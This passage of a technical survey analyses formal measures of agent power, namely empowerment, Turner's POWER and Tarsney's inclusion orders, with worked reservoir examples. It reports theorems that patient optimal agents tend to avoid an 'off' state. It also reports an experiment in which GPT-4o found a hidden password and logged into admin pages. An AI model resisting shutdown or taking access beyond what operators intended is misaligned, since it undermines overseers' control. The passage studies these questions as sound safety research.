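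Klyubin and colleagues tested their measure on an infinite grid. At each step the agent could move to one of the four neighbouring squares or stay put, and it could sense its own position. With no noise, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of squares the agent can reach. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares in n steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, from every starting point.

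Klyubin and colleagues then added a box. When the box was immovable and blocked the agent's way, empowerment fell slightly near it, to as little as 5.86 bits. When the agent could push the box and sense its position, empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now end on the same square with the box in different positions. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if the box did not exist. They used the same formula each time, and nothing in the program specified whether boxes were useful or obstacles.

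### Finding the best distribution over actions

When some actions are more reliable than others, the best distribution is rarely uniform. An algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972 finds it by repeated correction:

1. Give every action the same probability p(a).
2. Compute the overall probability of each result, p(s) = the sum over a of p(a) × p(s | a).
3. For each action, compute D(a) = the sum over s of p(s | a) × ln [p(s | a) / p(s)], which is large if the action's results differ from the overall pattern.
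4. Multiply each p(a) by e to the power D(a), then divide all of them by their total so that they again add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average of D(a), weighted by p(a), stops changing. Divide this average by ln 2 to get the capacity in bits.

Suppose a worn controller has one button that always empties the reservoir and another that leaves the water level at 0 or 10 metres with equal probability. If both buttons are equally likely to be pressed, the reservoir ends up empty three quarters of the time and the mutual information is 0.311 bits. D is about 0.288 nats for the reliable button and 0.144 nats for the other, so the first correction changes their probabilities to about 0.54 and 0.46. Further rounds bring the probabilities closer to 0.6 and 0.4, where D is the same for both buttons and the mutual information equals the capacity, 0.322 bits.

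Empowerment is hard to compute for large problems because there are so many possible action sequences. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten steps, so researchers use approximations.

### Continuous states and the scale set by noise

For the linear systems described earlier, a formula replaces the search. The agent's inputs u cause a displacement Cu from the default future z. Now add normally distributed noise:

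s = z + Cu + noise.

Let N be the covariance matrix of the noise, which describes how large the noise is in each direction, and let K be the covariance matrix of the inputs. Without a limit on effort, the agent could make any noise negligible by using large enough inputs, so we assume that the sum of its squared inputs is at most P on average.

The result has covariance CKCᵀ + N, and for someone who knows the inputs, only N remains. In n dimensions, a normal distribution with covariance V has entropy ½ log₂ [(2πe)ⁿ det V], and no other distribution with that covariance has more. Normally distributed inputs are therefore best. Subtracting the two entropies gives

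E = max over K of ½ log₂ [det(CKCᵀ + N) / det N].

With one input that moves one coordinate by the same amount, this becomes ½ log₂(1 + P/N), where P/N is the signal-to-noise ratio. The agent has 0.5 bits of empowerment when the ratio is 1 and about 3.3 bits when it is 100.

When the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, the formula splits into one term for each axis of the reachable ellipsoid. An axis with eigenvalue λ that receives an amount p of the total effort contributes ½ log₂(1 + λp/σ²). The best allocation, called water-filling, puts effort into the longest axis until the gain from additional effort there falls to that of the next longest, and then into both. For the two tanks, with P = 1 and σ² = 1, all the effort goes into the longer axis and the pump's operator has 0.60 bits of empowerment. With σ² = 0.01, both axes receive effort and the total is 4.73 bits. Ranking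 agents by empowerment therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the diameter of the ellipsoid when noise is heavy and, if they control the same number of coordinates, by its volume when noise is light.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) extends this calculation to nonlinear systems with weak controls by approximating the system as linear around the path it would follow without control. Empowerment then depends on how sensitive later states are to the agent's actions.

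Unlike diameter, empowerment does not depend on the units. If an invertible matrix M converts the coordinates, the covariance of the result becomes M(CKCᵀ + N)Mᵀ and that of the noise becomes MNMᵀ. Both determinants are multiplied by (det M)², so their ratio, and so the mutual information, stays the same. More generally, no one-to-one relabelling of states changes mutual information, so the V-shaped trough, which reversed the ranking by volume, cannot reverse the ranking by empowerment.

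This only works if the noise is a fact about the world. Suppose agent 1 can vary the depth with a standard deviation of 3 metres, agent 2 can vary the temperature with a standard deviation of 2 degrees Celsius, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre in depth and 1 degree in temperature. Agent 1 has 1.66 bits and agent 2 has 1.16. In Fahrenheit, agent 2's variation becomes 3.6 degrees and the noise becomes 1.8, so agent 2 still has 1.16 bits. But modellers often invent the noise. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, add a small amount of noise to the final state to keep the capacity finite. A modeller who worked in Fahrenheit and added noise of one unit to each coordinate would calculate 1.90 bits for agent 2, more than agent 1's 1.66. Inventing the noise amounts to choosing a norm, because it sets how many degrees are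 as hard to tell apart as one metre.

Leaving out the noise makes empowerment infinite, because a single real number can then carry unlimited information. Each hundredfold cut in the noise variance adds about 3.3 bits per controlled coordinate. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) suggests dividing sensor readings into intervals of a fixed size ε. This keeps the result finite but can create false differences in empowerment, as Salge and colleagues show in *Empowerment*. If readings are rounded to whole numbers, an agent that can move by 0.2 seems to have a choice at 1.5, where it can end up on either side of a rounding boundary, but no choice at 1.0.

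### Objections to empowerment

Empowerment doesn't depend on what anyone wants. In a drought, a town may need 10 metres of water. The exact controller has 1 bit of empowerment but can't provide that level, while the wide controller has only 0.21 bits and provides it six times in ten. Klyubin and colleagues left goals out on purpose, because they wanted a guide for agents that don't yet know what they will need. They summed it up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

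Experiments give this defence some support. Chung and colleagues had a program control simulated pendulums that started hanging down, and rewarded it only when they were upright. With the reward alone, the program never learned to swing them up. A program that maximised only empowerment, with no information about the goal, kept a pendulum on a moving cart upright 76 per cent of the time with one planning method. Combining empowerment with the reward raised this to 99 per cent. With a double pendulum, the same method achieved 3 per cent using empowerment alone and 46 per cent using both. Upright pendulums are easy to push in either direction, so the goal here happened to be a position with high empowerment. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an empowerment-maximising program will not seek a goal that lacks high empowerment.

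A second complaint is that empowerment treats trivial differences as control. The three colours of paint for the gate raise the exact controller's empowerment from 1 bit to 2. A supporter can reply that empowerment depends on the agent's sensors, so removing the colour sensor removes the extra bit, just as hiding the box did. But sensors are a poor guide to what matters. An operator who can flood a valley but cannot observe the water has zero empowerment. It is better to measure power over the world using the states themselves, but then somebody must again decide which states to distinguish.

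Turner and colleagues raise two problems with timing. First, empowerment may never settle as the number of steps grows. Suppose a ferry must sail every day, either from its harbour to any of three islands or from an island back to the harbour. Starting from the harbour, its captain has 1.58 bits after an odd number of days and 0 after an even number. Second, measuring control at one moment at a time can miss control over a sequence. Suppose two operators can each make a reservoir empty or full on Monday and on Tuesday, but the first must choose the same level for both days. Both have 1 bit of control over each day's level, but only the second can empty the reservoir on Monday and fill it on Tuesday.

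Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the capacity from actions to whole paths through the states as a possible repair. Tiomkin and colleagues define one version, generalised empowerment, as the capacity from a sequence of actions to a sequence of later states. By this measure, the first operator has 1 bit and the second has 2. However, pointless movement also increases it. A prisoner who can pace between two cells for ten steps has 2¹⁰ possible paths, or 10 bits, while someone who makes a single permanent choice among 500 careers has about 9.

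The number of steps also affects how empowerment ranks states. With enough steps, empowerment has the same weakness in a maze as a count of reachable states, since it doesn't distinguish a junction from a dead end. Chung and colleagues found that their controller was very sensitive to the planning horizon and that longer horizons did not always work better.

### Estimating the empowerment of learned agents

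Empowerment is a maximum over all possible behaviour, which is hard to compute for a robot or a language model. Researchers therefore often estimate effective empowerment, the mutual information under the behaviour they observe. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is a lower bound on empowerment. The bound can be very loose, because even an extremely capable agent has zero effective empowerment if it always takes the same action in a given state.

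An agent's actual control may also be lower than the theoretical maximum. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control the environment allows in principle, the control the agent believes it has, and the control it can actually exert.

Garg, Myers and colleagues try to estimate the maximum from recordings of simulated robots, without running the robots again, in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026). Their program learns 50 "skills", or ways of behaving, and adjusts them to make the futures they lead to as easy to tell apart as possible. Garg and colleagues add a little noise to the actions because the score would otherwise reach its ceiling as soon as no two skills passed through the same state, however close their paths were.

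The resulting maps look sensible. In a maze, empowerment was highest at the junctions, fell in dead ends, and collapsed at the entrances to teleporters that sent the robot to a random place. In another environment, it rose as a four-legged robot approached a ball and dropped when the robot kicked the ball away. Nobody can compute the true values in such environments, so the maps can only show that the estimates are plausible. Garg and colleagues also found that changing the noise by a factor of a thousand hardly affected the estimate, although in theory less noise should raise it. One possible reason is that their model represents each skill's futures as a bell curve of fixed width, which sets a scale that doesn't depend on the noise.

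In text, the same state can be described in different words, such as "the agent is at (1, 2)" and "located at x = 1, y = 2". In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) convert observations and actions into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then train one network to pick out the true later observation from random alternatives using only the current observation, and another to do the same using the action as well. Their estimate of effective empowerment is the second network's average advantage over the first.

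Researchers tested the estimates in two text-based games where they could compute the true values, a grid of boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The estimates put states in a similar order to the true values, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions of the grid, the estimates were typically off by 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for a method that counted each wording as a new state. When agents did not reason in writing before acting, their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

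Song and colleagues then tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of the four types of site, models with more effective empowerment also earned more reward. The correlations were high, from 0.83 to 0.94, but they are weak evidence because only four models were tested. In the fourth type, online shopping, there was no such relationship, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on finding the right page.

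The failures illustrate the earlier objections. The model Qwen2.5 scored well on the simulated Reddit site but did its tasks badly, because it left for real websites in 40 per cent of its attempts. In a customer-service test about retail orders, where every model failed at least 93 per cent of the tasks, the smallest model had the highest score. Its many invalid commands produced many different error messages, and the estimate counted this variety as control.

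In the experiment most relevant to AI safety, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shopping site's administration pages and hid the username and password on another page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, found them and logged in during 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. The negative score reflects error in the approximation, since true mutual information cannot be negative, but the gap was statistically significant. Nobody had marked the login as important or rewarded it. This suggests that such a score could help flag moments when an AI system gains access to more than its operators intended, though it would not flag a system that had found the password but not yet used it.

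## Averaging over possible goals: the POWER measure

Turner and colleagues propose a measure called POWER, which is the average success an agent could have across many possible goals. Empowerment, by contrast, doesn't take goals into account. POWER suits an agent that has to choose its position before it learns its goal. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that receives a new task from time to time, with as much free time as it needs in between. The agent does best if it uses that time to move to the state with the highest average value over the tasks it might receive next.

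### Building the formula

To compute POWER we need a state s, a discount factor γ and a probability distribution over reward functions. The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw a reward function R from the distribution. In the simplest case, every state gets its own independent reward, and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely.
2. Compute V(s), the expected total of discounted rewards under the best policy for R, starting from s.
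3. Subtract R(s), the reward for the present state.
4. Multiply the result by (1 − γ)/γ.
5. Average over all possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities.

In one line,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V(s) − R(s)].

Step 3 subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect the reward it receives for being there now. If all states have the same distribution of rewards, the subtraction lowers every average by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking. It can change the ranking if some states have a higher average reward than others.

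Step 4 adjusts for the length of the future. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by 1 − γ cancels that growth. Dividing by γ is needed because the first reward that counts arrives one step from now, when its weight is γ. After both corrections, the weights on future rewards add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of rewards and always lies between 0 and 1.

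At the reservoir, suppose the best setting gives an expected reward of m at every step once the water has settled. Then

V(start) = R(start) + γm + γ²m + … = R(start) + γm/(1 − γ).

Subtracting R(start) and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ cancels the discount factor and leaves m. An operator's POWER is therefore the average of m over all reward functions.

### POWER at the reservoir

Suppose one draw gives rewards of 0.9 for 0 metres, 0.3 for 1 metre and 0.6 for 10 metres. The exact controller's operator empties the reservoir and gets 0.9. The wide controller's operator also aims at 0 metres, and expects 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. Another draw might give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The exact controller's operator can then get only 0.5, by choosing 1 metre, while the wide controller's operator aims at 10 metres and expects 0.62.

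The exact controller lets its operator reach either of two levels with certainty. The highest of k independent uniform rewards averages k/(k + 1), as in the example of the painted gate, so the operator's POWER is 2/3.

For the wide controller, let q be the probability that a setting hits its level, and let each of the other two levels have probability (1 − q)/2. The highest of three rewards averages 3/4. All three together average 3/2, which leaves 3/4 for the other two, or 3/8 each. As long as q is at least 1/3, the operator does best by aiming at the level with the highest reward, so

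POWER = q × 3/4 + (1 − q) × 3/8 = 0.375 + 0.375q.

| Hit probability q | Wide controller | Exact controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (the settings make no difference) | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 (the original example) | 0.6 | 0.667 |
| 7/9 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.713 | 0.667 |
| 1 (the determinised model) | 0.75 | 0.667 |

The exact controller therefore gives more POWER in the original example, and the wide one gives more in the determinised model. The two are equal when 0.375 + 0.375q = 2/3, so the wide controller gives more POWER when q is above 7/9, or about 78 per cent. It gives more empowerment only when q is above about 90 per cent. A miss reduces POWER less than it reduces empowerment because the water still settles at a level with some reward.

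An operator with no control still scores 0.5, because a random level brings an average reward. Turner and colleagues prove that when rewards are independent and identically distributed, a state with only one possible future has a POWER equal to the average reward, and every other state has more. The wide controller adds 0.1 to this baseline of 0.5, and the exact one adds 0.167.

### Short and long horizons

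The discount factor matters once options take time to reach. Suppose an improved wide controller never misses but needs a day to warm up, and meanwhile the water stands at some fourth level that the operator can't influence. The first day contributes the average reward of 1/2, and the rest of the future contributes 3/4, so

POWER = (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4.

This exceeds the exact controller's 2/3 only if γ is greater than 2/3. An operator with γ = 0.5 scores 0.625 and would do better with the exact controller. At γ = 0.9, the score is 0.725.

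Researchers have mapped the same effect on small grids with independent uniform rewards, where an agent can stay on its square or move to a neighbouring one. In a maze with γ = 0.01, POWER was about the same at every junction, lower in corridors and lowest in dead ends. The theory predicts this pattern, because a very short-sighted agent cares only about the squares it can occupy next. It has two options at a dead end, three in a corridor and four at a three-way junction, so POWER is about 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 respectively.

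With γ = 0.99, the highest scores moved to a few squares near the centre of the maze. Two junctions that had equal scores for the short-sighted agent now had different scores, because the agent could get from one to any square in seven steps but needed at least ten to cross the maze from the other. The same shift appeared on an irregular grid with 220 squares.

A patient agent gains little by moving to the centre of these maps, though the colours can suggest otherwise. They run from the lowest score in each map to the highest, so a tiny gap looks as big as a large one. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 when γ = 0.99. A patient agent in a dead end can walk to almost any square and loses only a few steps' reward on the way.

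### From certain to uncertain worlds

The first version of the paper, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, covered only deterministic worlds, where every action has one certain result. Applying it to the reservoir would have required the determinised model, in which the wide controller gives more POWER. Later versions allow actions with several possible results, which reverses that ranking.

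The change also affected the theorems. In a deterministic world, an agent that follows a fixed policy eventually repeats a cycle of states forever, though the cycle may be a single state. The first version showed that, as γ approaches 1, POWER depends only on which cycles the agent can reach. With chance in the model, the same policy may lead to different cycles on different occasions. Later versions therefore replace cycles with recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time the world spends in each state in the long run. Each distribution is the limit of an occupancy measure as γ approaches 1.

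In the reservoir example, these distributions are the rows of the table of lotteries. In the determinised model, the wide controller can reach every final level that the exact one can, plus one more, so it ranks higher by the theorem. Once we include the misses, no renaming of the water levels turns a certain result into a lottery with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the theorem doesn't apply and we have to compute the scores, as above.

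### Why more options tend to win

The main theorems compare two actions available in the same state, say "stay" and "leave". They apply when swapping the names of some states matches everything the agent could do after leaving with something it could do after staying. The swap must not involve states that neither action leads to. Then, for most reward functions, staying is at least as likely to be optimal as leaving, and it leads to at least as much POWER. This holds for every discount factor.

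The proof is a counting argument. If a reward function makes leaving the best choice, exchanging the rewards of the states that the renaming swaps makes staying the best choice, because the rewards that made leaving best are now available by staying. Different reward functions remain different after the exchange, so staying is best under at least as many reward functions as leaving is.

When γ is close to 1, only the agent's long-run options matter. Turner and colleagues apply this to a small grid from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The agent can settle permanently in any of eleven states, one of which could represent being switched off. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, each of the eleven is equally likely to have the highest reward. A sufficiently patient agent therefore avoids the "off" state under 10/11 of reward functions, even if this takes complicated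 actions. By the same reasoning, most such agents would prolong a game of noughts and crosses, because a game in progress can still end in many final positions.

As in Pac-Man, the fraction depends on how many "off" states the model distinguishes. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that such results show much about real AI systems.

### What "most reward functions" means

The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions we get by rearranging its rewards among the states. Saying that "X does at least as well as Y for most reward functions" means that every orbit contains at least as many reward functions for which X does strictly better as ones for which Y does strictly better. Since POWER is defined for a distribution over reward functions, claims about POWER use orbits of distributions, which we get by rearranging the states in the same way.

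Suppose the rewards at the reservoir are 1, 0.5 and 0, which can be arranged in six ways. In four of them, the best level is 0 or 1 metres, and the exact controller's operator gets 1. In the other two, the best level is 10 metres, and this operator gets only 0.5. The wide controller's operator expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 in all six, so the exact controller does better in four of the six arrangements.

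If the wide controller's hit probability rises to 0.9, its operator expects 0.925 in every arrangement, which still loses to 1 in four of the six. But the wide controller is ahead on average over the orbit, 0.925 to 0.833, because it loses by only 0.075 in those four arrangements and wins by much more in the other two. Checking which controller wins a majority of the orbit leaves out the size of these differences, which POWER's average includes.

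At this hit probability, neither controller has more POWER for most distributions in the theorems' sense, which requires the claim to hold in every orbit. The independent uniform distribution is the only member of its orbit, because rearranging it gives the same distribution, and the wide controller has more POWER for it. In the orbit of a distribution that always yields the rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 in one fixed order, the exact controller has more POWER for four of the six distributions and the wide controller for the other two.

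*Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power* objects that this isn't what people mean by "most". Readers who hear that something is true for most reward distributions expect it to be likely under some broad, uninformative prior over all of them, but orbits only allow many separate comparisons, each within a small set. The paper also argues that the approach, in a sense, proves the thesis "by assuming the conclusion", and that the rearrangements ignore the structure of the MDP.

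Orbits are useful because a result that holds in every orbit covers all priors that treat all states alike. Such a prior makes every member of an orbit equally likely, so a majority in each orbit is also a majority overall. But people's goals don't treat all states alike. Suppose that nobody in the town wants the reservoir empty, so 0 metres always has the lowest reward. Then only two of the six arrangements of 1, 0.5 and 0 remain. With the original hit probability of 0.6, each controller wins one of them, so the exact controller no longer has a majority.

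Replacing orbits with a single prior over all distributions is hard because the space of distributions has infinitely many dimensions. A uniform prior on the interval from 0 to 1 gives each half a probability of 1/2. Halving an n-dimensional cube along every dimension produces 2ⁿ pieces, each with probability 1/2ⁿ. With infinitely many dimensions, each piece would have probability zero, so there is no uniform prior. The critique proves that a prior can assign a probability to the set of distributions under which one state has more POWER than another. It then tries two priors, but both amount to little more than assuming uniform rewards from the start, so which prior to use remains an open question.

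### When agents don't seek more POWER

If one state has more POWER than another, most agents will not necessarily head for it, although the phrase "optimal policies tend to seek power" suggests that they will. In one version of a counterexample, which TurnTrout (2019) credits to the AI researcher Rohin Shah in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school, which leads to a third career. A trade school graduate can also go on to college.

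Suppose that only careers bring rewards, that their rewards are independent and uniform, and that the student is very patient. All three careers are open from trade school, so its POWER is close to 3/4. Only two are open from college, so its POWER is 2/3. But the best career is one of the two college careers two thirds of the time, and a student who wants one of those goes straight to college. So trade school has more POWER but is the best choice for only a third of reward functions.

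The theorems don't contradict this, because their conditions don't hold here. Everything a student can do at college is also possible after trade school, but it involves the same careers, and the theorems require separate copies. A student who already knows the goal has no reason to go through trade school first just to keep the college careers open. To predict what such agents do, we have to count the final states that each action is the best way to reach. Here, that count is one career for trade school and two for college.

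This shows how much depends on when the agent learns its goal. A student who must choose a school now and will discover next year which career is best should pick trade school, since it leads to an average reward of about 3/4 instead of 2/3. POWER is the right quantity to maximise in that situation, but it less reliably predicts what agents with settled goals will do.

TurnTrout concluded that the early theorem "wasn't as suggestive as I thought" and softened the claims he had based on it. He also gave up the idea that agents, wherever they start, always head for the most powerful states, because some of those states are too far out of the way.

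In the discussion of that post, Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, suggested a different reason to seek power. If a few transitions between states are removed, a state that could lead to almost every other state usually still can, so an agent with an inaccurate model of the world is safer there than on a direct path to its goal. TurnTrout agreed with another commenter that gaining power is also a good rule of thumb for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead. Such an agent may care a great deal about the distant future, so a short planning range is not the same as a low discount factor. The theorems cover only agents that find the best policy for their discount factor.

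### How the distribution of rewards changes the verdict

The 7/9 threshold depends on uniform rewards. Suppose instead that each water level is acceptable (reward 1) with probability p and otherwise unacceptable (reward 0). The next table shows both operators' POWER when the wide controller hits its level with probability 0.8, and the hit probability at which their POWER would be equal.

| Probability p that a level is acceptable | Wide controller, q = 0.8 | Exact controller | Hit probability for a tie |
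|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

If few levels are acceptable, the exact controller will often offer none of them, so the third level is worth some unreliability. If nearly all levels are acceptable, the exact controller almost always offers one, and the wide controller's misses become the main risk. Choosing p therefore requires a judgment about how demanding goals usually are.

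All levels still have the same chances in these examples. Dropping that assumption allows much larger changes. With the original hit probability of 0.6, three other distributions give the following scores.

| Distribution of rewards | Wide controller | Exact controller |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 for 10 metres and 0 for the others | 0.6 | 0 |
| Always 1 for 0 metres and 0 for the others | 0.6 | 1 |
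| One uniform reward shared by 0 and 1 metres, another for 10 metres | 0.567 | 0.5 |

The last row may be the most realistic, since someone who is happy with an empty reservoir is unlikely to object strongly to a metre of water. Giving similar states similar rewards makes the measure take account of distances between states again. It also makes the exact controller's choice between 0 and 1 metres worthless, so the controller's POWER falls to that of an operator with no choice.

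The first row also shows a weakness. If the wide controller jams on its 10-metre setting, its operator has no control but still has a POWER of 0.6, compared with 0 for the operator of the exact controller. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, this kind of luck averages out to the same baseline everywhere. Under other distributions it remains in the score, and POWER then breaks Oberman's rule against counting a good future as power. A builder could subtract what the best single policy would achieve on average if the agent had to choose it before learning the reward function. The jammed controller would then score 0, but so would every position when there is only one possible goal, so the measure would capture only flexibility.

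Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution can be tailored to make almost any action look like one most agents would take. Even a mild change to the distribution can matter. In one small world, two actions are each optimal for exactly half of the reward functions when rewards are uniform. If high rewards are more common, so that the chance of a reward below x is x² instead of x, one of the actions becomes optimal for up to 54 per cent. That action leads to a mixture of two states' rewards, which has the same average as a single reward but varies less. In another world, with the same skewed distribution and γ = 0.12, the action that is more often optimal leads to less POWER.

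The defence of neutral distributions is that plausible goals, like most goals drawn from these distributions, seem to require the agent to stay active. Turner and colleagues mention cleaning a room, developing a vaccine and making coffee, none of which an agent can keep doing once deactivated. The argument is reasonable for survival, which nearly every open-ended goal requires. It gives less support to rankings of two positions that both leave the agent running, such as the two controllers, because those rankings are determined by the details of the distribution.

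### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

The theorems so far assume that agents follow the best policy for their reward function, which real agents rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, weaken this assumption. They consider any procedure that takes an adjustable setting, such as a utility function, and returns the probabilities that the agent brings about various outcomes.

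Their main example is Pac-Man with three outcomes: death by ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Suppose the utilities are 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. An agent that maximises utility walks into the ghost. If we swap the utilities of the ghost and the cherry, it goes for the cherry, and if we swap those of the ghost and the apple, it goes for the apple. These swaps turn every utility function that favours death into two that favour survival.

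In general, let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A procedure is retargetable from A to B if one fixed rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n rearrangements do this, and no two of them ever produce the same new setting, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. For the utility maximiser in Pac-Man, n is 2. The original theorems are the case where n is 1 and the procedure picks an optimal policy, so the extension also quantifies "most".

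Many procedures that are far from optimal are retargetable. One picks an outcome at random and survives with probability 2/3 whatever its setting. Another has a dial with six positions, and only position 1 leads to the ghost. A third is a learner that tries five actions, estimates their rewards and sticks with the one with the highest estimate. Any given action loses to the other four under at least four times as many reward functions as it beats them. A procedure that always chooses the ghost isn't retargetable, because no setting makes it choose anything else.

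The effect of the settings depends on whether they apply to actions or to outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose the player will die unless the first move is "down". If a procedure assigns rewards to first moves, most settings favour one of the other four moves, and the player dies. If it assigns rewards to final outcomes and plans ahead, most settings lead it to move down and survive, because far more outcomes can be reached after that move. Both procedures are retargetable, but only the second tends to choose actions that preserve future options.

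The game also illustrates what retargetability requires in practice. Far more of the screens the player could see after 1,000 steps are outside the first room than inside it, so a perfect planner with a reward for each screen would leave the room under nearly all reward functions. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out, so no choice of rewards can send it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli then consider an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword, and that receives a weighted reward for each type of item it holds. If some weights lead it to stay in the first room with a key, swapping the weights of key and sword sends it out to fetch the sword. They speculate that better algorithms tend to be more retargetable, since an algorithm is useful partly because people can direct it at many tasks.

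This removes one of the strongest assumptions behind the original theorems, but "most" still refers to rearrangements. A procedure can favour B in nearly every orbit and still choose A under the settings its designers use. Turner and Tadepalli also don't see how to apply their main theorem to partially observable models with infinitely many states. And the option that leads to a larger set of outcomes doesn't always have more POWER. Students who can be retargeted among the three careers will mostly go straight to college, which leads to two of the careers, even though trade school has more POWER.

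## Ranking positions by what they make possible

Calculating POWER requires a distribution over goals, and calculating a diameter requires distances between states. Dahl's most cautious rule, an inclusion order, requires neither. Tarsney extends this rule to a world with chance, then asks how many positions such a rule can rank while still predicting what agents will choose.

### Positions as regions of a triangle

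For Tarsney, a position is the set of lotteries, mixtures included, that an agent can choose from at some point in a decision tree.

With three final outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle. At each corner, one outcome is certain, and a point is closer to a corner the more likely that outcome is. The centre gives all three the same probability, and a point on a side gives the outcome at the opposite corner no chance. At the reservoir, the corners are 0, 1 and 10 metres. The exact controller's position is the side that joins 0 and 1 metres. The wide controller's position is a smaller triangle around the centre, with sides 0.4 times as long and one setting at each corner. A jammed controller's position is a single point.

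We can show an agent's goals by raising each corner of the triangle to a height equal to the utility of its outcome. The triangle then slopes, unless the agent values all three outcomes equally, and the height of any point is the expected utility of that lottery. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the highest point in its region.

Tarsney wants to predict choices without knowing the agent's goals, so he considers a "random agent", whose utility function comes from a distribution that satisfies three conditions:

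- Rearranging the utilities among the outcomes never changes their probability.
- Every range of possible utilities has some positive probability.
- The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

Many utility distributions satisfy these conditions, including independent uniform ones, and Tarsney's results are meant to hold for all of them. He distinguishes three predictions, in increasing strength, about a random agent choosing between two positions: it is at least as likely to choose the more powerful one as the other (weak), more likely to choose it (strict), or certain to choose it (absolute). An agent that finds both equally good picks one at random.

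### Inclusion and interiority

Under inclusion, position A gives at least as much power as position B if A offers every lottery that B offers, and strictly more if A also offers lotteries that B does not. For example, the exact controller gives more power than a copy of it without the 1-metre button.

Random agents choose the larger region more often than the smaller one, but not always. The highest point of the larger region is never lower than that of the smaller one, so no agent loses by choosing the larger region. Some agents gain, because A offers a lottery that B doesn't. B's region has no dents, so a straight line can separate this lottery from all of B's region. If the triangle slopes upwards across that line towards the lottery, the lottery is higher than everything in B's region. The same is true for all slightly different slopes, and together these have a positive probability.

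When one controller is missing a button, agents that prefer 1 metre to 0 choose the intact controller, and agents that prefer 0 metres choose between the controllers with equal probability. If no agent values the two levels equally, agents choose the intact controller three quarters of the time.

Oberman applies the same order to occupancy measures and points out that any measure of power that never falls when options are added agrees with this order on every pair the order ranks.

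Tarsney's second relation, interiority, requires B's region to lie inside A's without touching its edge. Raising the wide controller's hit probability from 0.5 to 0.6 meets this requirement, because it enlarges the controller's triangle on every side. When interiority holds, a random agent chooses A with probability 1. The best lottery in B lies inside A's region, so A also contains every lottery close to it, including a better one that shifts a small amount of probability from a worse outcome to a better outcome.

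Since every such agent gains from the better position, each would accept some risk to get it. Suppose an operator values the three levels at 1, 0.5 and 0. Upgrading the wide controller's hit probability from 0.5 to 0.6 raises its value to this operator from 0.625 to 0.7. If the upgrade might fail and leave the water at the worst level, the operator should still try it if the chance of failure is below about 11 per cent.

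Tarsney uses these two relations to support more familiar claims about what agents tend to seek. A surviving agent can usually choose to do nothing, which leads to roughly the same lottery as its destruction would. Its options therefore include roughly what death would bring, and normally more. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. For the operator with the two unlabelled buttons, pressing either one gives the same lottery, the point halfway between 0 and 1 metres. Reading the wiring diagram expands the available lotteries from that point to the whole side of the triangle.

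### Changing the names of the outcomes

Inclusion can't compare an agent that controls the water with one that controls an election, because neither can bring about the lotteries that the other can. Tarsney reasons that if we don't know what an agent wants, its power shouldn't depend on which outcomes it can influence. His other two relations therefore allow us to rename the outcomes in B before comparing the regions. Permuted inclusion requires the renamed region to lie inside A's, and permuted interiority also requires that it not touch the edge of A's region.

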